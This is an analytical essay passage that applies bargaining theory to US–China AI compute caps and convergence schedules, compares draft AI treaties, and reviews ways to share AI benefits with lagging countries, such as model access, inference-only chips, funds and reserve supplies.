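The leader in an AI agreement could act early by quitting or refusing the next cut, then using its remaining advantage to build systems that the laggard could not match. Although this would probably not involve an attack, Fearon's reasoning still applies if the leader can secure something now that it could not secure later.

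### Powell's condition

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large a shift in power has to be before a deal must break down. Two sides share benefits worth 1 in each period, which can be a year. A benefit one year away is worth δ today, where δ is a little less than 1, so all present and future benefits together are worth B = 1/(1 − δ). M₁(t) is what the rising side could secure by force in year t, and M₂(t) is what the declining side could secure. The deal breaks down if

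δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

The left side measures how much the rising party's power grows in a year, and the right side is what the two parties together save by not fighting.

The condition comes from the best offer the rising side can make. It can give up all of this year's benefits, but it cannot credibly promise to accept less in future than it could then take by force. If the declining side values this offer less than what it can secure today, it acts today.

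Now let the laggard be the rising side. Suppose a conflict would destroy a fraction d of all benefits, and the laggard would win it with probability p this year and p′ next year. Powell's condition becomes

(δp′ − p) × (1 − d) > d

A schedule might raise the laggard's chance of winning from 20 to 50 percent, with δ = 0.95 and d = 0.1. If convergence takes one year, the left side of the inequality is about 0.25, well above d, so the leader breaks the deal. If it takes ten years in even steps, the chance rises by only 3 percentage points in the first year and the left side is less than 0.02.

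But a leader can look more than one year ahead. *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2015) shows that slow but persistent shifts can also cause war. Applying the same reasoning over ten years means replacing δ with δ¹⁰ and p′ with the laggard's final chance of winning. The left side is then 0.09, so the slow schedule still holds, but only narrowly, and only if the laggard leaves nearly all the benefits to the leader in the early years. If the leader is more patient, with δ = 0.97, the left side is 0.15 and the ten-year schedule fails too.

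The result depends heavily on how costly it is to break the deal:

| Cost of breaking the deal (d) | Convergence in one year | Convergence in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.27, leader breaks it | 0.10, leader breaks it |
| 10% | 0.25, leader breaks it | 0.09, leader can keep it |
| 30% | 0.19, leader can keep it | 0.07, leader can keep it |

A war between nuclear powers would destroy far more than 30 percent of what they value, so a convergence schedule is unlikely to start one by itself. Quitting an agreement would do much less damage. But if both governments believe an AI race could end in catastrophe, that risk is part of d, and quitting could bring large losses as well. A schedule is therefore more stable when both sides take the danger seriously, though a government that expects its rival to race anyway may still race too.

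### If AI matters less to power

These numbers rest on the assumption that equal entitlements would give the laggard an equal chance of winning a conflict. Suppose instead that full convergence raised its chance only from 20 to 30 percent. With d = 0.1, the left side would be at most 0.09, and the leader could accept convergence in a single year.

The shift would probably be smaller, because nuclear arsenals, alliances and ordinary industry would not converge along with chips, and the leader would keep its engineers and trained models. China also has far less compute than the United States but trails it by only about seven months, which suggests that a lead depends on more than compute.

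Governments act on what they believe, however. The American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 8 September that if China "were to pull away from us on AI, then nothing else would matter", according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. A government with this view would see even a modest convergence schedule as a large loss of power. The political scientist Jack Levy notes that a shift in power can prompt preventive action well before the rising side overtakes, because it already weakens the stronger side's bargaining position.

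### Why a leader might stop before parity

In Powell's model, the rising side grows stronger whatever its rival does. Under a convergence schedule, part of the shift in power depends on the leader retiring its own chips, so the leader can stop that part by refusing the next cut.

This resembles a dispute over land that adds to its holder's military strength. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin apparently thought he needed to defend Leningrad. Fearon explains that the Finns did not trust Stalin to stop there, since the islands would have helped him demand more.

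In a later model of such disputes, which Powell describes, Fearon found that the two sides never fight if each concession shifts the balance of power only slightly. The rising side keeps asking for a little more, and the other is always just willing to agree. Bargaining can fail if a single concession shifts the balance sharply, for example because it includes a mountain pass. Powell calculates that if fighting destroys a fraction d of the benefits, this shift must be at least d/(1 − d) to make fighting certain. With d = 0.1, that is about 11 percentage points.

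In an AI convergence schedule, one cut may matter far more than those before it. If a certain amount of compute lets a country automate its AI research, that cut is the one that brings the laggard up to that amount. A leader could make every earlier cut in good faith and still refuse that one.

Even without a threshold, equal steps in compute are not equal steps in power. The earlier ten-year example moved countries from their shares of world compute in spring 2025 to their shares of world population. The last column shows how the balance between the two largest holders would change:

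| Year | United States | China | China's part of the two countries' total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 15% | 17% |
| 5 | 39.5% | 16% | 29% |
| 8 | 18.2% | 16.6% | 48% |
| 9 | 11.1% | 16.8% | 60% |
| 10 | 4% | 17% | 81% |

China's share rises by 12 points in the first five years and by 21 points in the last year. If the chance of winning a conflict followed these figures, the final step would fail Powell's condition with d = 0.1 and δ = 0.95. An American government that looked ten years ahead would not start the schedule, because the left side of the condition over the full period is 0.29.

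If a leader cares about the distant future as much as the present, and breaking the deal means a 10 percent loss, it can accept a total shift of at most about 11 percentage points, however slowly the shift happens. The laggard's chance could then rise from 20 to 31 percent. If power is proportional to compute, the leader would let its advantage shrink from four to one to about two to one, but no further.

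A leader might also accept only distant cuts, which are easy to promise because a later government would have to make them. The laggard knows that. If it has to accept inspections and limits today in return for American cuts in year 8, it faces a commitment problem too, because it can't be sure the United States will make those cuts.

Domestic politics could make a convergence schedule even harder to keep. Powell shows that a ruling faction may choose conflict over a settlement that is better for the country as a whole, if conflict improves its chances of staying in office. A president who expected to lose an election over retiring American data centres might break the schedule even if it served American interests.

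### Why a laggard might leave after catching up

A freeze gives a laggard little reason to join beyond the safety it brings. A convergence schedule gives it a better reason, but that reason weakens over time.

Suppose the laggard rises from 20 units of compute to 60 over ten years while the leader falls from 100 to 60. If the laggard leaves after year 2, it gives up 32 units of future increases and faces a leader with more than three times its compute. If it leaves after year 9, it gives up only 4 units and is almost level with the leader. After year 10, the laggard has no further increases to lose. By then the leader has made all its cuts and would gain most from reversing them.

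Parity can also be fragile because each side may want to break out first if doing so gives it an advantage. In Powell's model, no agreement is safe if the sides are patient and 2f(1 − d) > d, where f is the amount by which going first raises a side's chance of winning and going second lowers it, and d is the share of the prize that fighting would destroy. If d = 0.1, an increase from 50 to 56 percent from going first is enough. A head start of a few months on a secret training run might provide that.

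*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that Fearon's two mechanisms, especially the commitment problem, create a significant risk of pre-emptive war shortly before one state builds superintelligence. Fearon is more cautious about the role of first-strike advantages. He could not find leaders who reasoned this way even in July 1914, and he thinks these advantages mostly make other disputes harder to settle. An effective cap would also keep everyone away from superintelligence, but it would have to remain effective after the two sides became equal.

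### What governments and companies want

No government or leading AI company appears to have proposed parity or any other fixed ratio between the United States and China. The positions that American officials and companies took in 2026 suggest they would oppose one.

In May, Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, published the clearest case for a larger lead. Its paper *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies may be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead in frontier capabilities", roughly two to three times the present lead. Anthropic wants the US government to stop chip smuggling, restrict Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres, and punish distillation of American models. The House of Representatives passed a bill on foreign data centres in January by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate had not passed it by May.

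Anthropic has a commercial interest in these measures, since it competes with Chinese developers. Its main argument, however, is that the Chinese Communist Party should not have the best AI systems, because Anthropic expects AI to make repression much easier and to change the military balance. It also argues that a close race would pressure companies to release models before testing them properly, which agrees with some of the race models in the previous section.

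NDTV Profit's *Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI* quotes Bessent rejecting a pause: "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause." Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China* reports that he also told a congressional committee it was "very important" to keep advanced chips from other countries. A convergence schedule would require the opposite policy, because most laggards could not use a larger entitlement without buying those chips.

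In September President Trump and President Xi agreed on a dialogue about AI, which Washington calls "super intelligence", and on a channel for reporting serious incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese statements, which are nearly identical apart from that term and both include exchanging views on risks and benefits. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that China's foreign ministry avoided a quarrel over the name, saying that it "respects the US side's wording".

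Bessent described the dialogue in a speech on 10 November, a week before he was due to travel to China for another meeting between the presidents. He expected the two sides to compare how they test models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same article reports that Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

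Chinese officials have said less in public about the lead, but Victor Gao, vice-president of a Chinese think tank, told a conference in Malaysia that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance". He does not speak for the government, and refusing to let another country dominate is different from asking for equal entitlements. Still, his remark suggests that Beijing would react badly to a proposal to freeze the American lead.

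### Does a lead bring the other side to the table?

Anthropic believes talks on safety go best when the United States has a large advantage in capability. In its preferred version of 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, which gives Washington "significant leverage" to get Beijing's cooperation on AI governance and trade. Export controls on chips are the main way to build that lead. If China had little hope of catching up, it would have less to lose from a cap.

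VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports some support for this from Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official. He thinks cooperation talks are difficult partly because China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He also thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the two countries can manage for now.

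The objection is that a lead can be enough to get an agreement signed but not to make it last. If China were two years behind, it might accept poor terms, but it would have a reason to leave as soon as its position improved. Under a convergence schedule, its position would improve every year, and American leverage would shrink at the same rate.

Building a larger lead is also a planned shift of power, but this time China expects to weaken. By Powell's reasoning, China would have a reason to act before the gap widens. It could step up smuggling and distillation, or use its control of rare earth metals, which Gao suggested would let it deny the United States its ambitions. It could also put more money into its own chips. Anthropic argues that this last effort is failing, citing an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.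 If so, controls are likely to keep putting pressure on China for some years.

Pressure helps in bargaining only if the other side can end it by agreeing to something. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions worked partly because a country could escape them by joining. Anthropic does not say what China would have to do for Washington to lift export controls, and it prefers a future in which the US lead keeps growing. Such controls may keep China behind, but they give it no particular reason to accept a cap.

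The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 gives some support to both views. It allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to the United States or Britain. Japan had wanted a better ratio but signed anyway. In 1934 it demanded equality, did not get it, and gave two years' notice that it would leave. An agreement that preserves a lead can therefore be signed and last for more than a decade, but the laggard may leave once it thinks it can do better alone.

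### Could the treaty's design help?

Smaller steps help if the leader cares mainly about the next few years, but they help less if it is patient. Each step also has to shift the balance of power only a little. In the ten-year example, shifting the balance between the United States and China at an even pace would mean cutting the American share by about 24 percentage points in the first year instead of 7. The alternative is a longer schedule, which laggards would resent.

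Negotiators could require the leader to retire more chips only after inspectors confirm that the laggard has stayed within its limits. This protects the leader from a laggard that is already cheating and gives the laggard a reason to comply until the next cut. It does not solve the commitment problem, because a laggard with a perfect record for ten years could still break out of the limits in the eleventh. It also needs inspections that do not exist yet. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that even the new incident channel would first require both countries to make their own companies report serious incidents.

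Review clauses let the parties adjust a schedule as they learn more about the technology, but they also give the leader an opportunity to stop. If either side can halt the schedule at a review, the laggard will expect the leader to do so before parity and will place little value on the later cuts. It would be better for the schedule to continue by default, unless both sides agree to change it or inspectors find a serious breach.

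Reserve capacity looks more promising. The leader would switch chips off and store them under inspection instead of destroying them, and could restart them if the laggard broke out. Fearon points out that a declining state would have no need to act early if it could commit itself to resist later demands. Stored chips would make resisting easier. If they limited the laggard's final chance of winning to 40 percent, the ten-year schedule with d = 0.1 would hold even with the more patient leader, for whom it failed before.

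A reserve would disadvantage the laggard, because a leader with 60 units running and 40 in storage is not really its equal. It would also be expensive to guard and maintain indefinitely. Powell describes a separate route to war in which deterring a rival for ever costs more than trying to remove the threat. President Eisenhower worried about this in 1953, when he wrote that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". An AI reserve would cost far less than a nuclear force, and its chips would become outdated, so it might work best as a temporary protection that shrinks as trust grows.

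The last remedy is to require enough notice of exit for the other side to respond. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months. A country that had cut its chips from 100 units to 60 would need about five months to return to 100 at the recent growth rate of world compute, and longer if chip factories had closed under the cap. A year's notice therefore seems a sensible minimum, with all limits and inspections staying in force until it ends. But notice helps only if the country leaves openly. Japanese designers, for example, were already working on battleships almost twice the permitted size before the naval limits expired at the end of 1936.

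## What can laggards be given besides a larger allowance?

A convergence schedule requires leaders to give up compute, and they may refuse to start, or may stop partway. Laggards might accept a cap without such a schedule if they got something else worth having, such as guaranteed access to finished models or a vote on how the cap works. AI treaties drafted by researchers include a little of this, mostly in general terms.

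### What two draft treaties offer

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains a draft treaty under which every party would ban AI systems trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Systems trained with between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP would stay legal, but their developers would have to follow safety rules, for example on outside audits and information security.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI propose the same upper limit, under an agreement led by the United States and China. They want a halt that could last decades, until researchers know how to build AI far more capable than people without losing control of it.

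| | Miotti | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| No new training above | 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| Supervision above | 10^21 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP |
| Same limits for every country? | Yes | Yes |
| Larger models that already exist | Illegal to keep or use | Legal to use |
| Changes to the limits | Yearly review, with reductions expected | Possible after the agreement takes effect |
| Offer to other countries | Good-faith cooperation on spreading benefits | Security, and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses |

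Most governments could afford a training run at this ceiling. If an H100 performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 278,000 chip-hours, which would cost roughly $700,000 at a rental price of $2.50 an hour. Data and engineers would cost extra, but a laggard would not need a national chip programme to train the largest model the rules allow.

The drafts differ more in how they treat existing models that exceed the cap. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Under Miotti's Article II, its users would have to give it up, and American companies would lose their largest models too. Under the MIRI agreement, everyone could keep using such models but no one could train another that large, so the leaders would keep their lead in existing models.

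Scher and colleagues nevertheless list among their agreement's drawbacks that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". This seems right over time, since others could still catch up to the ceiling. They accept the loss because they consider a race far more dangerous, and because they estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months.

Miotti expects the limits to fall as better algorithms make smaller training runs dangerous. His Article III sets no rate but requires a review at least once a year. If the ceiling fell to a third of its level each year, it would be about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP after four years. Neither Article II nor Article III exempts a model that was legal when its developer trained it, so a country that spent its first AI budget on a run of 9 × 10^23 FLOP might have to stop using the model a year later. A leader could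 retrain at little cost. An exemption for older models would protect laggards, but it would also protect any old model that later proved dangerous.

Miotti's Article VII has one sentence on benefits, which obliges parties to "collaborate in good-faith" on measures to spread them globally. It specifies no sum, payer or deadline. Scher and colleagues treat benefits mainly as a way to get reluctant countries to join, alongside economic sanctions. A laggard's negotiator could not show their government that either promise has a definite value.

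### Lighter duties for small developers

Both drafts base duties on training runs rather than on a country's wealth. This saves laggards the cost of audits and adds little danger, as long as the threshold is well below the level at which models become dangerous.

The rule on chips is harder on laggards. Under the MIRI agreement, nobody may keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility, and 16 H100s cost only about $500,000 in 2025. A university in Nairobi with 20 H100s would have to put them under monitoring, as Google would, but Google already has large data centres and staff to deal with inspectors.

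A higher limit for laggards would be an obvious concession, but it would be risky because 160 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in ten weeks at the speed assumed above, while 16 would take about two years. It would be safer to keep one limit for everyone and have richer members pay for the monitored facilities.

Lighter duties are also a small gift. A government with almost no AI industry gains little from a promise not to regulate it heavily.

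### Who wants to share, and why

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) covers most of the alternatives to a larger allowance. It describes three things leading countries could share: the resources for building AI (such as chips, data and skilled people), access to finished systems, or part of the money that AI earns.

They also find three conflicting motives. Some supporters want economic growth in poorer countries. Others want those countries to control their own technology. Leading states may share to win partners, enforce export controls or open markets for their companies. Cheap access to an American model could satisfy the first group and the American government without giving poorer countries the control that the second group wants.

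The third motive is probably the most useful for a cap, because it gives leaders a selfish reason to help laggards. Leaders could make access conditional on compliance with safety rules, so that laggards would lose it by leaving. Powerful countries could also use access to force unrelated concessions, as Dennis and colleagues warn, and a leader may even see that as an advantage.

### Access to approved models

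A leader gives up the least by letting laggards use a model it has already trained, provided that inspectors have tested the model and approved it for general use.

Access to AI for everyday questions takes a modest amount of computing power. One prompt takes about 10^15 FLOP, based on Bornstein and Bedi's figures for OpenAI. A country of 50 million people who each send three prompts a day would need around 6,000 H100s, if each chip averages 3 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At $30,000 each, these would cost about $180 million and make up less than 0.05% of the world's AI compute. Peak hours would require more chips, and AI agents that work on a task for hours would require far more.

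The risk depends on what the approved model can do. *The Closing Window* (2026), which examines a regime based on the MIRI proposal, assumes that countries may run today's systems freely because they are not catastrophically dangerous. If developers created dangerous systems, inspectors would also have to monitor inference (running finished models). They could look for forbidden uses, such as work on biological weapons, or check that chips run only approved models. Even small clusters would need monitoring if they could run a dangerous system.

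A guarantee of access may also provide no new access. Dennis and colleagues point out that people in most countries could already use ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta's Llama 3.1 without a treaty. Many others lack computers or a reliable internet connection, which a right to use a model would not give them. For countries that have the connections, a treaty would add only a promise that access will continue.

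### Chips that can run models but not train them

Sharing chips is more dangerous than sharing access, because most chips that can run a model can also train one. Gan points out that if every country obeys a pause but compute keeps growing, the later a laggard secretly resumes training, the less time it will need to reach the frozen frontier, even though it starts no closer to it.

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers published a working paper proposing a "hardwired" pause, which could separate the two uses. Factories would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making inference-only chips. Governments would register the older chips, check that nobody trains frontier models on them, and retire them as the new ones arrive.

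Training repeatedly changes a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers, while inference only reads them. The design relies on this difference. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher and one of the researchers, explained in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that an inference-only chip restricts operations that training requires. Designers could also make the chip run only models that have passed safety tests.

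In the strictest version, the manufacturer builds one model's weights into the chip. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) describes an existing example, the HC1 from the start-up Taalas. Researchers behind another design predict that it would be about 1,000 times as energy-efficient as ordinary AI chips. Fixed weights remove only part of the energy use, because the chip must still move data that changes with every request. But even a small part of the predicted saving would help countries with little electricity.

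If chips could only run inference, laggards could receive many of them without gaining the means to train a frontier model. Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers*, stresses that such chips would be useless for advancing the frontier even if stolen or smuggled. The objection that a freeze on chip stocks would harm hospitals and schools would also be much weaker, because the stock of inference-only chips could keep growing.

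Three of the researchers, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, estimate that such a pause could last "a decade or more", depending partly on how fast training becomes more efficient. They give this estimate in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, an article that Mint carried in English.

A rough calculation shows why efficiency matters. Krueger, who also worked on the paper, reports that governments could locate and control more than 99.9 percent of existing chips. On Stanford HAI's estimate of the world total, the other 0.1 percent would be about 17,000 H100-equivalents. William Fithian, a statistician in the group, told Nautilus that OpenAI probably trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, in four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. If those were H100s, repeating the run on the 17,000 missing chips would take two to three years. If training became three times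 as efficient every year, an evader who started two years into the pause would need about three months.

This case is pessimistic because Astra's chips were probably faster than H100s, a single evader is unlikely to hold every missing chip, and repeating Astra's training would not advance the frontier. Algorithms should also improve more slowly if nobody is allowed to test them at scale. But the ten-year estimate would be much too high if research continued at its present speed or if governments missed 1 percent of chips instead of 0.1 percent. Krueger's figure also comes from a committed supporter, the founder of an organisation that warns of AI's dangers and wants an indefinite moratorium.

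The plan has other weaknesses that matter to laggards. It assumes that the United States and China both want to pause, and would abandon the pause only if they could not check on each other. The companies that own the approved models could become what Eichengreen and colleagues call "privileged monopolists", able to charge high prices because nobody may train a competing model. A treaty could require them to license their models at a regulated price. Inference-only chips do not prevent misuse, because an approved model that is good at programming can still help a hacker.

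### Money and training

Money is the safest thing to give laggards because a government can spend it on electricity, schools or internet connections, none of which brings it noticeably closer to a dangerous model. Dennis and colleagues mention cash transfers, shares in AI companies and a global development fund. They consider basic digital infrastructure and AI applications for development low-risk enough to fund immediately.

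The sums so far are small. Current AI, a foundation launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, began with commitments of $400 million. At the New Delhi summit a year later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global fund of $3 billion to build AI capacity in developing countries. That target is less than half a percent of what the largest American technology companies are spending on compute this year. Still, at the prices used above, $3 billion would buy 100,000 H100s, enough to answer everyday prompts from more than 800 million people, though buildings, electricity and staff would cost extra.

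An AI fund could pay the extra costs of compliance, as the ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund does. It could cover a monitored data centre, because accountants can check the price. But there would be no agreed way to work out compensation for a frontier model that a country promised never to build, because that model has no price to check.

Training people has a different weakness, because they can emigrate. Lawfare cites an estimate that more than two-thirds of the top AI researchers working in the United States trained abroad. A scholarship programme for Ghanaians might therefore produce more engineers who work in California than in Ghana. Programmes that also pay for jobs and equipment at home would do better, but they cost more.

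### A jointly run laboratory

A joint laboratory would give laggards a share in frontier research without each needing its own national programme. Miotti's Article VI provides for an international agency that would itself study highly powerful AI, aiming to develop it only "for the benefit of the whole of humanity". Eichengreen and colleagues more modestly suggest "scientific preserves" under international control, where researchers could still use training-capable chips for declared work.

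A shared laboratory is safer than ten competing ones if its members would otherwise race, and inspectors would have only one place to watch. But sharing a laboratory does not make the research safe. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone, including an international body, can yet align advanced AI with human values. If they are right, a shared laboratory that built a superintelligence would be as dangerous as a national one. It could reasonably work on safety below the ceiling, but not on raising the ceiling until it had strong evidence that this was safe.

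Members would also have to agree on who receives the results. CERN, the European physics laboratory, avoids most of this dispute because its founding convention requires it to publish its work. An AI laboratory could not publish the weights of a dangerous model. Its poorer members would have to rely on a promise that they could use what it built. Engineers returning home would still take with them some knowledge of how to build it.

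A laboratory run by the United States and China alone would do even less for other laggards. It might calm the rivalry between the two, but Brazil and Kenya would gain nothing unless its charter gave them a right to the results.

Even part-ownership does not guarantee a country its share. In the 1970s Iran bought a stake in Eurodif, a uranium-enrichment plant in France. The stake entitled Iran to a tenth of the output, but it never received any enriched uranium. Relations collapsed after the 1979 revolution, and Iranian officials later used the episode to argue that Iran had to enrich uranium itself.

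### A voice in decisions

The MIRI agreement sets equal limits but gives states unequal power to change them. The United States and China would be the first members of the Executive Council that governs it. Scher and colleagues expect states with significant power or leverage over AI development to join them, which leaves out most laggards. They want a small council so that it can change the rules quickly when the technology changes. Under Miotti's draft, every party would attend the yearly review, but the agency he proposes would adjust the thresholds.

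China offered developing countries another forum in July 2025, when it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. It presented the organization partly as a way to help the Global South build capacity. A seat there would not by itself give a country any influence over a cap agreed between the United States and China.

Laggards could also be given votes. This could make a cap less safe if each voter could block an emergency reduction, but the risk is much smaller if laggards vote on other matters. A small council could lower the ceiling at once, while a majority that included laggards would have to agree to any increase, to the list of approved models and to any decision to cut off a country's access. Leaders would dislike this, but it would give laggards control over the decisions that affect them most. Laggards would also need money for technical staff, because a delegate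 who cannot judge a safety test has to trust the leaders' experts.

### What if the supplier cuts off access?

The main objection to all of this is that countries with access to AI but no ability to build it depend on those that can. The South Centre raised this at the UN in general terms, and events in 2026 made it more concrete. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June and then restricted OpenAI's. thezvi's *AI #173*, a newsletter from the first week, reports that the administration would let Anthropic's Fable return once the company fixed a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The newsletter calls this impossible, because a model that writes secure code well can also find weaknesses.

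Fable's return depended on its safeguards, not on the conduct of any customer's government, so a treaty clause against political blackmail would not have kept the model available. A safety agreement can hardly forbid emergency withdrawals either, since one of its purposes is to make it possible to withdraw a dangerous model.

Lawfare discusses a ban on foreign nationals using American flagship models, which shut out many engineers at the companies that built them. It predicts that other countries will turn to open models, most of which are Chinese. Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think are already built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

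Changing suppliers helps only while the new supplier is willing to provide access. alignmentmyth, in *Did The Race Stop Being About Intelligence?*, cites a Reuters report that Chinese officials had discussed limiting overseas access to the country's most advanced models, including open-weight ones, but had made no decision. People would keep the weights they had already downloaded, but a government can stop the release of the next version.

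A laggard is best protected against losing access to an approved model if it holds the weights on its own servers, because it can then keep running the model after a quarrel with the supplier. With ordinary chips, it could also retrain the model and remove its safeguards, so this suits only models that would be safe for anyone to have. A chip with the model built in gives similar protection without that danger, because nobody can change the weights.

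The drawback is that nobody can repair them either, so if testers found a serious flaw in the model, owners would have to replace the chips. A country that distrusted its supplier might refuse to hand over the old ones. Chips also wear out. A supply guarantee would therefore need to include spare chips held by the laggard, perhaps enough for several years, and a promise of replacements whenever inspectors withdraw a model.

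One precedent is the backup supply of nuclear fuel for countries that do not make their own. In 2019 the International Atomic Energy Agency opened a bank of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan. The bank holds up to 90 tonnes and was funded by about $150 million in voluntary contributions. A member that cannot buy fuel on the market may buy from the bank if it meets the agency's conditions, which include compliance with inspections. It does not have to give up its right to enrich uranium.

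In an AI version, an international agency could own data centres in several countries and use them to run approved models for any member that loses its usual supplier. The agency would stop serving a member only after a joint finding that the member had broken the treaty. For the country of 50 million people in the earlier example, 6,000 H100s would cover everyday use. A shared reserve could be smaller than the sum of its members' needs, since they would rarely all lose access at once, although an American withdrawal like the one in June could cut off nearly all of them together.

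Spare uranium can be stored for years, but a reserve of models would fall behind if suppliers kept improving theirs. A cap that froze capability would keep the reserve useful for much longer. This makes the guarantee easier to honor, provided that the models' owners have to deposit a working copy before the agreement starts, since asking for one after a dispute has begun would be too late.

These guarantees could satisfy a government that wants AI for its clinics and offices, but would not satisfy one that wants its own frontier developer for military or industrial reasons. China already has several such developers and would gain little from access to approved foreign models, but it could gain a verified halt by the United States.
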